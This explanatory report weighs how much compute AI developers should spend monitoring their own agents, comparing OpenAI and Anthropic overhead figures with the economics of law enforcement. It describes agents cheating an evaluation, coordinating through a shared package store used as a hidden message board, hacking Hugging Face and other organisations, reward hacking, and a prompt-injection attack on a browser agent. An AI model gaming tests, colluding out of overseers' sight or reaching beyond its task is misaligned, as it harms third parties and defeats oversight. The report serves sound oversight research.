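# How much of an AI workforce should be devoted to watching the rest

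## What does it mean to devote a share of AI work to monitoring?

AI monitoring is the use of AI systems to examine the work of other AI systems, so that people learn of misconduct and can act on it. AI developers now monitor the work their own AI does inside the company. Monitors need the same kind of computer chips as the work they examine, so a chip being used to check transcripts is unavailable for writing software or running experiments. How much to monitor is therefore a spending decision, like how many auditors a bank hires or how many police a city employs. Published figures are hard to compare because they include different costs and are calculated as shares of different totals.

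### Agents and compute

A large language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on enforcing rules on agents, describes how an agent works. A user types an instruction, for example to make a bank transfer whose details are in an email. A control program, called the harness, sends the model the instruction and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model responds with a single tool call, such as a request to open the mailbox. The harness runs the call, adds the result to the record and sends the record back to the model. This loop repeats until the model's output marks the task as complete. The finished record is called the agent's transcript, or trajectory.

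A chatbot answers one question at a time, while an agent can carry out many steps on its own. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) gives the example of an agent that could take one research question and do a whole literature review, searching for papers, filtering them and summarising what is left. Nobody needs to approve the steps in between, some of which have effects in the world. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), models that keep working for a long time have more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use of such a model, OpenAI saw failures that its earlier tests had missed. It paused access and added monitoring of whole trajectories before restoring it.

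*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines compute as shorthand for the hardware, software and infrastructure that AI runs on, and inference as running a trained model to get output. Agents use inference compute when they work, and so does a monitor that is itself a language model, so we can measure monitoring as a fraction of the compute used for the work. Inference also takes place during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times and the training process strengthens whatever earned a high score, so a developer has agents to watch well before it releases a product.

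### How one AI system monitors another

A monitor is an AI system or a person that examines an agent's work for misconduct and can raise an alert. The main kinds of evidence are the agent's actions, written reasoning and internal activity.

Actions are the commands, file edits and messages in the transcript. *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* (2026) describes a monitor of this kind that uses little compute. The researchers put an instruction and the agent's trajectory into one message, turn off the monitor's reasoning, and take its verdict from a single pass through the model.

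Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text that many current models generate before they answer or act. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested how much reading this text helps monitors, using 13 evaluations across 24 environments. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Monitors also improved when they had more compute to reason with, and they improved faster when they could read the agent's reasoning. OpenAI warns that results from constructed tests may not carry over to misbehaviour in real use.

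Internal activity means the numbers, called activations, that a neural network computes on the way to each token. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to recognise a pattern in these activations. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which is scoring well on a task without doing what its designers intended. It also reports probes that detect it. Probes add little computation because the agent's model has to compute the activations anyway.

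Developers combine these methods. The system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. This is tiered monitoring, in which all work gets a check that uses few resources and flagged work gets more intensive checks. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes monitors that review transcripts after the agent has acted and pass suspicious ones to human reviewers. Because these monitors run after the fact, they can't block the actions they find, but they may prevent later ones.

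### Misconduct, misuse and error

People use the word "monitoring" for three jobs. The first is watching for misconduct by the AI itself, where an agent does something that neither its user nor its developer authorised. The second is filtering misuse, where a customer asks for something harmful and the model might comply. The third is checking for ordinary errors, such as a wrong figure in a spreadsheet. The subject here is misconduct, and the other two are included for comparison where they show the resources a kind of checking needs or the problems it catches.

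According to Goodfire, in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation. This is a clear case of misconduct by AI agents, which is a different problem from the one addressed by a filter that screens customers' requests.

Error is harder to separate from misconduct, since both can leave the user with broken work. The monitor instructions in *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* distinguish them by what the agent was trying to do. The monitor should pass actions that reasonably serve the authorised task, even if the agent is "mistaken, inefficient, incomplete, overconfident", but flag deleted evidence and fabricated success. Failing to fix a bug is therefore an error, which becomes misconduct if the agent reports that it fixed the bug. Error checking has its own research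 literature. For instance, *AgentSoV* (2026) studies where to place a limited number of checks in a team of agents so that engineers can trace a fault to the stage that caused it.

Confusing the three jobs leads to wrong estimates. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, cut the compute overhead of one safeguard from 23% to about 1%. That safeguard detects policy violations in model outputs, so it is mainly a misuse filter. The 1% figure is a poor guide to the compute needed to follow an agent through hundreds of steps, each of which may look harmless alone.

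Some cases belong in two categories. Srikumar and Nguyen also describe a web page with hidden instructions that sent Perplexity's Comet, an agent that operates a browser, to a user's banking site to extract credentials. An outsider caused this, but the agent's actions were still unauthorised, and a misconduct monitor could reasonably flag them. Developers don't always separate the categories either. In its headings, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* puts close monitoring under internal deployment, but groups misuse and misalignment (AI behaviour that conflicts with human intentions) together for products that customers use.

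### Overhead and share

Monitoring overhead is the compute spent on monitoring divided by the compute of the monitored work. Monitoring share is the compute spent on monitoring divided by all compute, monitoring included. If monitors examine all the work, the conversion is:

share = overhead / (1 + overhead)

overhead = share / (1 − share)

If an AI workforce does 100 units of work and 20 units of monitoring, the overhead is 20/100, or 20%, and the share is 20/120, or 16.7%. The two figures are almost the same when there is little monitoring, so an overhead of 5% is a share of 4.8%. The gap widens as monitoring grows. An overhead of 100%, which means one unit of monitoring for each unit of work, is a share of only 50%.

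The picture changes when monitors examine only part of the work. Coverage is the fraction of AI work that any monitor examines. An overhead of 20% on a tenth of all work amounts to 2% of the compute of that work as a whole, and the monitoring share is 0.02/1.02, or just under 2%. In general:

share = (coverage × overhead) / (1 + coverage × overhead)

The figure of roughly 20% in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) is a percentage of "the inference compute being monitored", so it doesn't mean that a fifth of the company's computers are used for monitoring. For that reason, GovAI asks companies to publish the fraction of model outputs they monitor, broken down by type of deployment.

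The compute needed to run a language model grows roughly with the model's size and the number of tokens it processes. If a monitor is one-tenth the size of the agent and reads each of the agent's tokens once, its overhead is therefore about 10%. If it instead rereads the whole transcript after every step, then over 20 steps of equal length it reads 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 steps' worth of text rather than 20, and the overhead rises to 105%. Engineers can avoid most of that increase by storing intermediate results. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) measured a monitor that did reread the context each time, so it treats the result as an upper bound. It also had to fix the length of an agent's step at 256 generated tokens to keep the denominator of the overhead stable.

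The numerator depends just as much on what one chooses to count. In *MCAIR* (2026), scoring an agent's internal activations takes less than 0.2 milliseconds per call to the model. That figure leaves out the time to move the activations off the graphics chip and everything that happens when the monitor triggers a correction. Counting the corrections would not always raise the total. In a test built around failures, runs with correction used 33% fewer tokens than runs without it for one model and 21% fewer for another, because the corrections changed what the agents did next.

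A compute ratio leaves out some of the expense of monitoring. Srikumar and Nguyen point to the expense of storing logs of every step, and to the people who must judge each alert, many of which turn out to be false. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can come close to a larger model's ability while being easier to monitor, but it needs more inference compute, which the company calls a "monitorability tax". That extra compute would count as ordinary work, so it would lower the measured monitoring overhead.

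### Coverage and intensity

Intensity is how thoroughly a monitor examines each piece of work it checks. A quick probe is low intensity. A large model that reads the full transcript, reasons at length and asks the agent follow-up questions is high intensity. Overhead in effect measures average intensity, and coverage can't be inferred from it. Intensity can also vary widely around that average. In a tiered system, nearly all the work gets a brief check, and a few transcripts get an investigation that takes a lot of compute.

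The same money buys very different protection depending on how a developer divides it between the two. Suppose the budget is 2% of the compute of all work. One developer spends it on a thorough check of a randomly chosen tenth, and the check notices 90% of the misconduct in the work that it examines. The detection probability, meaning the chance that a given act of misconduct is noticed, is then 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. Another developer spreads the budget thinly over everything with a check that notices only 30%, and detects more than three times as much. But if the first developer could pick out in advance a tenth of the work that contained 80% of the misconduct, the thorough check would notice 72% of the total and win easily. (These numbers are invented, and real detection rates depend on the monitor and the work.)

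### When to stop spending

The standard rule in economics is to increase spending on monitoring until the last dollar prevents just a dollar's worth of harm. If another dollar would prevent two dollars' worth, the developer is spending too little. A monitoring programme can prevent far more harm in total than it costs and still be too large, if the last tenth of its budget prevents almost none.

An invented example shows how the rule works. A developer's agents use $100 million of compute a year, and monitors cover all of their work, so each percentage point of overhead costs $1 million. Without monitoring, misconduct would do an expected $50 million of harm, and detection always comes in time to avert it. Detection has diminishing returns: with an overhead of x percentage points, monitors notice a fraction 1 − e^(−x/5) of the misconduct, which is 63% at 5 points and 86% at 10. The value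 of a little more monitoring is the slope of that curve times the harm, or 10 × e^(−x/5) million dollars per point. Setting this equal to the cost of $1 million gives x = 5 × ln 10, or about 11.5 points. Changing one assumption at a time moves the answer a long way:

| Assumption | Best overhead | Best share |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case: $50 million of expected harm | 11.5% | 10.3% |
| Expected harm of $500 million | 23.0% | 18.7% |
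| Expected harm of $5 million | 0% | 0% |
| Detection improves four times more slowly with spending | 18.3% | 15.5% |
| Another safeguard has already halved the harm | 8.0% | 7.4% |

No percentage is right in general, because the answer depends on how much harm the agents might do, how quickly detection improves with spending, and what else the money could buy. A weaker monitor can raise or lower the best share. In the starting case it calls for more spending, but if the expected harm were $15 million, the better monitor would justify an overhead of 5.5% and the weaker one would not be worth running. The example also assumes that monitoring doesn't change how much misconduct agents attempt. If the prospect of being caught deterred them, monitoring would be worth more.

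Alternatives to monitoring have drawbacks too. OpenAI lists alignment training and security measures alongside monitoring as its safeguards, and the same rule applies to all of them, so the last dollar spent on each should prevent the same amount of harm. Sandboxing, which restricts what an agent can reach, limits the damage it can do, but Bengio and colleagues observe that it also limits the tasks the agent can complete. Srikumar and Nguyen consider the objection that companies should rely on such restrictions instead of monitoring, and reply that restrictions only work against failures somebody has predicted. That is a good argument for some monitoring, but it doesn't show how much is needed.

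The rule applies within a company as well as between companies. Srikumar and Nguyen complain that enterprises currently decide what to monitor based on engineering budgets rather than risk. They would put more monitoring on an agent that runs compliance checks on a loan application than on one that summarises meeting notes. If a company applied a single percentage to all its agents, it would monitor the meeting-notes agent too much or the loan agent too little, and probably both.

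The result also depends on whether harm to everyone is counted or only harm to the developer. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI developers bear only part of the potential harm from the risks they create. If misconduct by the agents in the example threatened $500 million of harm to the world but only $50 million to their developer, a developer that counted only harm to itself would stop at an overhead of 11.5%, half of what the full harm would justify.

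## How much do AI developers spend on monitoring now?

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI published an estimate that monitoring costs roughly 20% as much as the inference being monitored. It said the cost varies substantially between training and evaluation workloads but gave no range. Anthropic's much lower figure of about 1% is for its misuse filter.

### What OpenAI's 20% covers

OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which is already publicly available, uses tools. On 7 August the company determined that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. It then extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*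 describes the requirement as covering all inference with Astra, which is broader than what OpenAI announced.

Before the change, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments of its frontier models and on its frontier reinforcement learning runs. It considered these the riskiest workloads because they can combine a very capable model with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. It did not monitor all the other training and inference in which models used tools. The 20% is therefore an estimate made within weeks of a large expansion of the monitoring system.

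In a reinforcement learning run, the denominator for monitoring overhead includes the inference that the model uses to attempt tasks, but not the compute used to adjust its weights afterward. For example, if a run uses 60 units of compute on attempts and 40 on adjusting weights, monitoring at a 20% overhead takes 12 units, which is 12% of the 100 units that the run itself uses.

According to The Next Web, an OpenAI spokesperson told The Register that the cost reflects internal research and that OpenAI won't pass it on to customers. Monitoring an agent that a customer runs could need more or less than 20%, depending on what the agent can access and how long it works.

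OpenAI also didn't say in its August announcement how the 20% was split between the parts of its tiered system. The activation probes probably account for little of it, even though they run at every token. If the automated investigators account for most of it, the overhead depends mainly on how often the first check flags something. That would help explain why the overhead varies so much, since an agent taking a hacking test does suspicious-looking things far more often than one solving algebra problems.

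Some costs of monitoring don't appear in a compute ratio. When the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Somebody has to be on call, and a paused run may leave chips idle. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while it tested its research environments and extended its monitoring, and on 18 August its largest planned frontier run was still on hold. Monitoring wasn't the only reason for these delays, because OpenAI was also improving its security and gathering evidence about its models' alignment. But two weeks is about 4% of a year, so delays like this can matter as much as several percentage points of compute overhead if the chips have nothing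 equally useful to do.

### The incident that widened coverage

OpenAI's stated reasons for expanding its monitoring were Astra's hacking ability and the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents. The attack began in ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI was using the test to measure Sol and an internal research model that it didn't intend to release.

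*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, traces the agents' behaviour to tasks with no valid solution. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to break into by the intended route. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat the scoring system, and discovered that they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to try to learn how the scoring worked.

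According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code in 41 of its servers' worker processes and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and linked it to the intrusion the next day.

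The models were running without the cyber safeguards and automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI concludes that its production guardrails would have recognised the activity as unsafe. OpenAI was responsible for the models and is judging in hindsight, but if it is right, the main problem was that it had a suitable monitor and wasn't running it on some of its most dangerous work. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Fortune (2026) that he was "not really sure" why any leading developer wouldn't constantly monitor its agents' logs.

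More compute alone would not have been enough, however. On 27 June, almost two weeks before the attack, a security tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that the agents were using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July, agents' heavy use of the store caused an outage, after which OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access. It closed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents began exploiting another weakness. Monitoring also requires people who can understand an alert and have the authority to act on it, and a budget that counts only chips omits them.

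### Why Anthropic's figure is so much lower

Anthropic's 1% comes from its constitutional classifiers, which screen customers' conversations with its Claude models for attempts to obtain dangerous help, for example with biological or chemical weapons, including attempts that use jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training). Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early prototype that used a lot of compute and refused too many harmless requests, and an updated version that used "moderate" additional compute. Anthropic later reported that the updated version used 23.7% more compute, and that the next version used only about 1% more.

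Most of the saving came from using less compute on ordinary conversations. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combines the output of separate classifiers with that of probes trained on the model's own activations. The paper reports a 40-fold reduction in compute relative to a baseline classifier that the same researchers built. Relative to the 2025 system, the fall from 23.7% to 1% is about 24-fold. The new system refused only 0.05% of production traffic, and in more than 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found an attack that extracted answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

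The cheaper method saves computation by reusing the main model's work, as an earlier Anthropic experiment shows. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised inference costs by about 25%. The researchers' best alternative, which reused the main model's work, added the equivalent of one more layer to the stack through which that model processes text.

It is tempting to see a pattern in 20%, 23.7% and 25%, as if monitoring naturally cost between a fifth and a quarter of the work. The similarity is probably a coincidence. The 25% reflects the relative costs of running two particular models. OpenAI's 20% is an average over cheap checks on everything and expensive investigations of a few cases. The two companies' current systems also have different tasks:

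| | OpenAI's agent monitoring | Anthropic's misuse classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Reported overhead | Roughly 20% | About 1% |
| Date | August 2026 | January 2026 |
| Denominator | Inference in the monitored research workloads | Inference by the model that the classifiers protect |
| Problem | Agents exceeding their authority | People seeking dangerous help |
| Evidence | Activations, reasoning and long sequences of actions | Activations and the text of a conversation |
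| Response | Staff investigate and may pause the run | The system blocks the answer |

A misuse classifier can often judge a conversation by its subject, since instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them. But whether an AI agent's action is misconduct usually depends on what somebody authorised it to do. The agents in ExploitGym were assigned to hack, and their attack became misconduct when they turned to systems outside the test. To detect this, a monitor would need a description of the task and would have to follow the agent's progress. It may have to read a long way back, and METR found that most of the transcripts it examined were very long, often many millions of tokens.

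Anthropic's progress gives some reason to expect OpenAI's overhead to fall, as engineers usually find ways to make the first version of a system more efficient. A fall to 1% looks much less likely, because OpenAI's system already uses probes on activations, which helped Anthropic reduce its overhead so much, and its overhead is still 20%. Further reductions would have to come mainly from sending fewer cases to the investigators or using fewer resources on each investigation, and either could cause the system to miss more misconduct.

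### The cost of looking back

A developer that doesn't monitor its agents while they work may have to examine the records later. Fortune reported that by early August OpenAI had used 3 million GPU-hours to investigate the Hugging Face incident. A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. Outside experts valued this computing time at $4 million to $15 million. It is equivalent to about 6,600 chips running day and night for the 19 days between OpenAI's discovery and the article.

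OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company at first treated the attack primarily as a security problem, but later saw it as a case of models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Other agents with hard tasks might have done something similar, so OpenAI extended its search and began working back through its training and testing records month by month.

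According to OpenAI's 30 September update, quoted in Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, this review covers about 50 petabytes of records (50 million gigabytes) and uses about 7,000 GPUs at a cost of more than half a million dollars a day. *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* (Kitson, 2026) reports the same daily cost and volume of data. The numbers are at least consistent with one another, since $500,000 a day for 7,000 GPUs is about $3 per GPU-hour, within the range Fortune's experts used. A month at that rate costs about $15 million.

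Even so, OpenAI can't have a capable model read everything. If all 50 petabytes were plain text, at about four bytes per token, they would contain about 12.5 quadrillion tokens. A system that read 400 million tokens a minute would need about 59 years to read them. OpenAI instead starts with a broad search, passes the results through three rounds of AI review, and has human investigators look at the remaining cases. Anything the first search misses will probably stay undiscovered.

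By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity. A notice doesn't always mean that an agent obtained private information or broke into anything, because OpenAI also sends one when an agent affected a service's availability, and it says it errs on the side of notifying. One month into the review, OpenAI had found no other compromise on the scale of Hugging Face's, but some cases were still serious. In June, agents accessed four Australian government bodies' websites in ways those bodies had not authorised. OpenAI discovered this in mid-August and told the agencies between 10 and 24 September, about three months after the event.

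METR's investigation was much smaller. Two of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in API credits (prepaid access to OpenAI's models), which OpenAI provided for free. METR accepted no payment. The $400,000 excludes the investigators' salaries and the time of the OpenAI researchers who answered questions and collected data. It is also based on API prices, which differ from the cost of running the chips, so it isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's half a million dollars a day.

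The $400,000 in credits works out to about $300 for each of the 1,300 transcripts, although some of the credits went on analysing the message board. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym experiments, and examining 10,000 of them as intensively would cost about $3 million. METR avoided this cost because it knew what it was looking for. For the last visit, OpenAI used a simple text search to select transcripts of agents that had interacted with the message board. A monitor looking for an unknown kind of misconduct couldn't select transcripts this way.

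METR was limited by access as well as money. OpenAI initially allowed it to process 40 million tokens a minute, then raised this to 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third. Hall and Thompson (2026) note in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that the investigators had to ask repeatedly for these increases. OpenAI's filters for hacking-related content also interfered with METR's investigation of hacking until the company gave it a version of Sol without them. An outside investigator with the same budget but only ordinary customer access could not have done nearly as much.

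The scope was narrow for the price. METR looked mainly at the week from 7 to 13 July, and didn't examine the earlier incidents in training or the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. It delegated much of the reading to AI agents, whose mistakes took the investigators some time to notice. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators of future incidents to be able to run all the models involved, reproduce their behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases. It also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes, which would require retraining models and could cost far more than reading transcripts.

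Half a million dollars a day would also pay for monitoring $2.5 million worth of inference a day from the start, at a 20% overhead. A review of old records eventually ends, while continuous monitoring lasts as long as the agents run, so the review may be cheaper if serious misconduct is rare. But a review can't stop an attack that is already over, and for Hugging Face and the Australian agencies it mostly determined how late they got an explanation.

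### Monitoring as a share of all compute

OpenAI did not say in August what share of its total compute it monitors, as The Next Web points out. Without that number, nobody outside the company can convert the 20% overhead into a monitoring share. The possible answers cover a wide range:

| Monitored inference as a fraction of all other compute | Monitoring share at a 20% overhead |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0% |
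| 25% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 16.7% |

The last row is an upper limit that OpenAI can't reach at this overhead, because some of its compute is used for work with no agent to watch, such as adjusting a model's weights. The first two rows seem more plausible for a company that also trains models and serves a very large number of customers, but that is a guess. The 7,000 GPUs reviewing old records would add to these totals. Their work is monitoring by any reasonable definition, but the August estimate could not include the figures that OpenAI published for them in September.

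Any share calculated for August would also have gone out of date quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports that its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and that their total use is growing rapidly. If tool-using agents use a growing part of OpenAI's compute and the company monitors all of them, the monitoring share will rise even if the overhead stays at 20%.

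Outsiders can't work out the missing figures from the Hugging Face incident either. METR says OpenAI removed some quantitative details from its report to protect intellectual property, including some about the length of the transcripts and the scale of the ExploitGym experiments. Readers could have used those details to estimate how much compute the agents used, and so what it would have cost to monitor them at the time.

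Anthropic's 1% excludes whatever the company spends on watching its own agents, so it can't supply the missing figure. Anthropic has reason to watch them, since Fortune reports that it searched its records after the Hugging Face attack and found three unrelated cases of its AI going beyond its limits in a similar way.

Companies that rent a model generally can't see its activations, so they can't run the probes that make the first check so cheap for the model's developer. They would have to pay for another model to read the transcripts. Anthropic's experiment with Haiku and Sonnet suggests an overhead of around 25% for a single reading by a smaller model, before any closer investigation of what it flags.

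## What does the economics of enforcement say about how much to detect?

Current spending doesn't show how much a developer should spend on detection, but economists have studied a similar problem since 1968, when Gary Becker published an article on how much a society should spend on catching offenders and how severely to punish them. In the simplest version of his theory, the best policy is to punish severely and detect rarely. Later economists found reasons to punish less, and sometimes to detect more. The best amount of detection depends heavily on which punishments are available.

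### Becker's model

Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), a reprint of the 1968 article, assumes that a person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. In this model, offenders differ from other people in their costs and benefits, so explaining crime requires no special theory of criminal character.

Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, write this choice as an inequality. Suppose a person would gain g from a harmful act, the detection probability is p, and anyone the authorities detect pays a fine of f. The person commits the act if

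g > p × f

The right-hand side is the expected fine. The inequality assumes that people are risk neutral, which means a 10% chance of losing $10,000 is exactly as bad for them as losing $1,000 for certain.

Society wants to minimise its total loss from crime and from fighting crime. In Becker's notation, the loss is

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b × p × f × O

O is the number of offences, which falls when detection or punishment increases. D is the damage offences do, minus what offenders gain from them. C is the cost of catching and convicting offenders. The last term is the cost of punishing offenders, where b is the cost to society of each dollar's worth of punishment an offender suffers. For fines, b is about zero, because somebody else receives the money the offender loses. For prison, b is more than one, because the prisoner suffers and the public also pays for the guards.

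Subtracting the offender's gain makes sense for a factory that would save $5,000 by releasing waste that does $1,000 of damage, since society is better off if the factory releases the waste and pays for the damage. It makes less sense for violent crime. George Stigler, in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974), first published in 1970, doubts that society puts any positive value on what people gain from murder or arson. Polinsky and Shavell reply that leaving these gains out would mainly strengthen the case for deterrence. Leaving them out can also greatly change the best amount of detection, as a numerical example below shows.

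If the probability of detection is fixed, the best fine is the harm divided by that probability, or h/p. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) gives the example of an act that does $1,000 of harm and has a 25% chance of detection. The best fine is $4,000, which makes the expected fine $1,000. People then commit the act only if they gain more from it than the harm it does to others.

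### Why fines should be high and detection rare

Becker's main addition to earlier theories was to let society choose how much to detect as well as how much to punish. Suppose society raises the fine in the example from $4,000 to $10,000 and lowers the detection probability from 25% to 10%. The expected fine is still $1,000, so nobody behaves differently, but it needs far fewer inspectors.

As long as offenders could pay more than the current fine, society can raise the fine, lower detection in proportion and save on enforcement. The best fine is therefore the largest one that offenders can pay, and detection should be only as frequent as that fine requires. Becker set no upper limit on the fine, so in the risk-neutral version of the model the best detection probability is as close to zero as possible.

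In practice, people can't pay more than they have. For an act that does $1,000 of harm, the detection probability needed to make the expected fine equal the harm is

p = 1,000 / largest payable fine

If an offense does $1,000 of harm and offenders can pay fines of up to $10,000, deterring everyone whose gain is less than the harm requires a 10% chance of detection. If they can pay only $1,250, it requires an 80% chance. If they can pay less than $1,000, even certain detection won't deter all of these offenders.

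Actual enforcement partly fits this theory. Polinsky and Shavell's 2005 survey reports arrest probabilities in the United States of about 14% for burglary and car theft, and the tax authorities audited only 1.7% of individual returns in 1995. But penalties were often much too small to make up for such rare detection. The usual civil penalty for underpaying tax through wrongful conduct was 20% of the unpaid amount, on top of the tax, so a person who evaded $1 of tax could expect to pay about 2 cents. To make honesty the cheaper option, the authorities would have to detect more than 83% of evasion at that penalty, or charge evaders about 59 times the unpaid tax at that audit rate.

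Polinsky and Shavell conclude that governments could raise many fines and cut enforcement spending without reducing deterrence. They also think deterrence is probably too low in many areas. The expected fine for driving drunk, for example, was about $13 per offence in 1986 dollars, while the expected harm was about $48.

### Why the best policy is less extreme

Governments don't take everything a person owns for dropping litter, even though the simple model implies that they should. Economists have proposed several changes to the model that make smaller fines optimal.

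**Limited wealth.** When offenders can't pay a large enough fine, society can add a prison sentence, but longer sentences may be a poor substitute for detection. The first year in prison may be worse than the tenth, and people tend to care less about years that are far away. Suppose offenders consider a doubled sentence only 1.5 times as bad. Society can then cut detection by only a third without losing deterrence, and the expected time in prison rises by a third. The added prison time may cost more than the reduced detection saves.

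Another option is to punish a dangerous act before it does harm. Polinsky and Shavell describe a chemical tank with a 10% chance of a leak that would do $10 million of damage. A fine of $10 million after a leak would give the owner the right incentive, and so would a fine of $1 million for using the tank. A company worth $2 million could pay only the second fine. But somebody has to inspect tanks to impose the second fine, whereas a large leak may be obvious. An offender's limited wealth can therefore be a reason to watch more behaviour as well as to watch it more often.

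When an employee can't pay a fine, the law can fine the employer instead. If the employer's expected fine equals the harm, it has a reason to supervise its staff and can choose the cheapest way to do so. Prison for the employee may still be useful, because an employer can do little more than cut someone's pay or dismiss them.

Most people are risk-averse, meaning they would rather lose $1,000 for certain than take a 10% chance of losing $10,000. Becker thought this strengthened the case for rare, severe punishment, since large, unlikely fines are especially good at deterring such people. Polinsky and Shavell agree that risk-averse people are easier to deter, but they also count the burden of risk on people who commit the act anyway, which Becker's basic formula leaves out. When society raises the fine and lowers detection to keep deterrence constant, these people are no better off, but the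 government collects less money from them on average. The fine is then no longer a costless transfer, so a smaller fine with more frequent detection can be worth the additional enforcement cost.

Risk aversion doesn't always raise the best detection probability, however. Kaplow (1989), in *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, gives an example in which people each have 12 units of wealth and can commit an act that does 1 unit of harm. Nine-tenths of them would gain 0.1 units from it, and the rest would gain 1 unit. If they are risk neutral, the best policy deters only the first group, with a fine of about 12 units and a detection probability of 0.83%. If they are risk averse, they are easier to deter, so the best fine falls to 9.84 units and the best detection probability to about 0.6%. But when Kaplow makes detection much cheaper, the best policy for risk-averse people is to deter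 everyone, with a detection probability of 3.9% and the largest possible fine, because then nobody bears the risk of being fined.

This objection to severe fines also depends on who is at risk of paying them. If the law punishes only people who break a clear rule, and never makes a mistake, anyone can avoid the risk by following the rule. Polinsky and Shavell find that the largest possible fine is again best in that case, even if people are risk averse.

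**Mistaken convictions.** Real enforcers do make mistakes, and both kinds of mistake weaken deterrence. Let a be the chance that an examination clears a guilty person, and c the chance that it condemns an innocent one. If enforcers examine innocent and guilty people equally often, a person commits the act if

g > (1 − a − c) × p × f

Suppose p is 10%, f is $10,000, a is 20% and c is 10%. A guilty person expects to pay $800 and an innocent person $100, so the act adds $700 to the expected fine, instead of the $1,000 it would add without mistakes. Stigler likewise argues that convicting the innocent encourages crime, because people gain less by obeying the law. Restoring the full $1,000 would require examining 14.3% of people. But each examination now deters less crime, which is a reason to do fewer. Polinsky and Shavell find that either effect can be larger, so mistakes may raise or lower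 the best amount of detection.

If everyone is risk neutral, false accusations don't justify smaller fines, because raising the fine and lowering detection also reduces the number of innocent people who are fined. The result changes if the harm from a false accusation grows more than proportionally with the penalty. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) studies audit risk for people who try to game a classifier. A private firm that ignores the harm to people it falsely accuses would choose the largest allowed penalty and the least detection, but a moderate penalty can be best for society once that harm is included. If the harm grows with the square of the penalty, the best penalty doesn't depend on how much people gain by cheating, so if that gain doubles, society should keep the penalty the same and double the detection probability.

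Severe penalties can also make detection or conviction harder. Becker mentions that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very large, and offenders may put more effort into hiding.

**Marginal deterrence** means giving someone who has already decided to commit an offence a reason to choose a less harmful one. Stigler's example is a thief who would lose a hand for stealing $5 and so "had just as well take $5,000". If every theft carried a 10% chance of a $10,000 fine, the expected fine would be $1,000 however much was stolen, and a thief willing to accept it would take as much as possible.

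Penalties should therefore rise with harm, so most have to be below the maximum. The drawback is that penalties for minor offences may have to be so low that many more people commit them. It can help if society also puts more effort into catching people who do more harm. Polinsky and Shavell suggest giving the police more resources to catch kidnappers who kill their victims than to catch those who don't.

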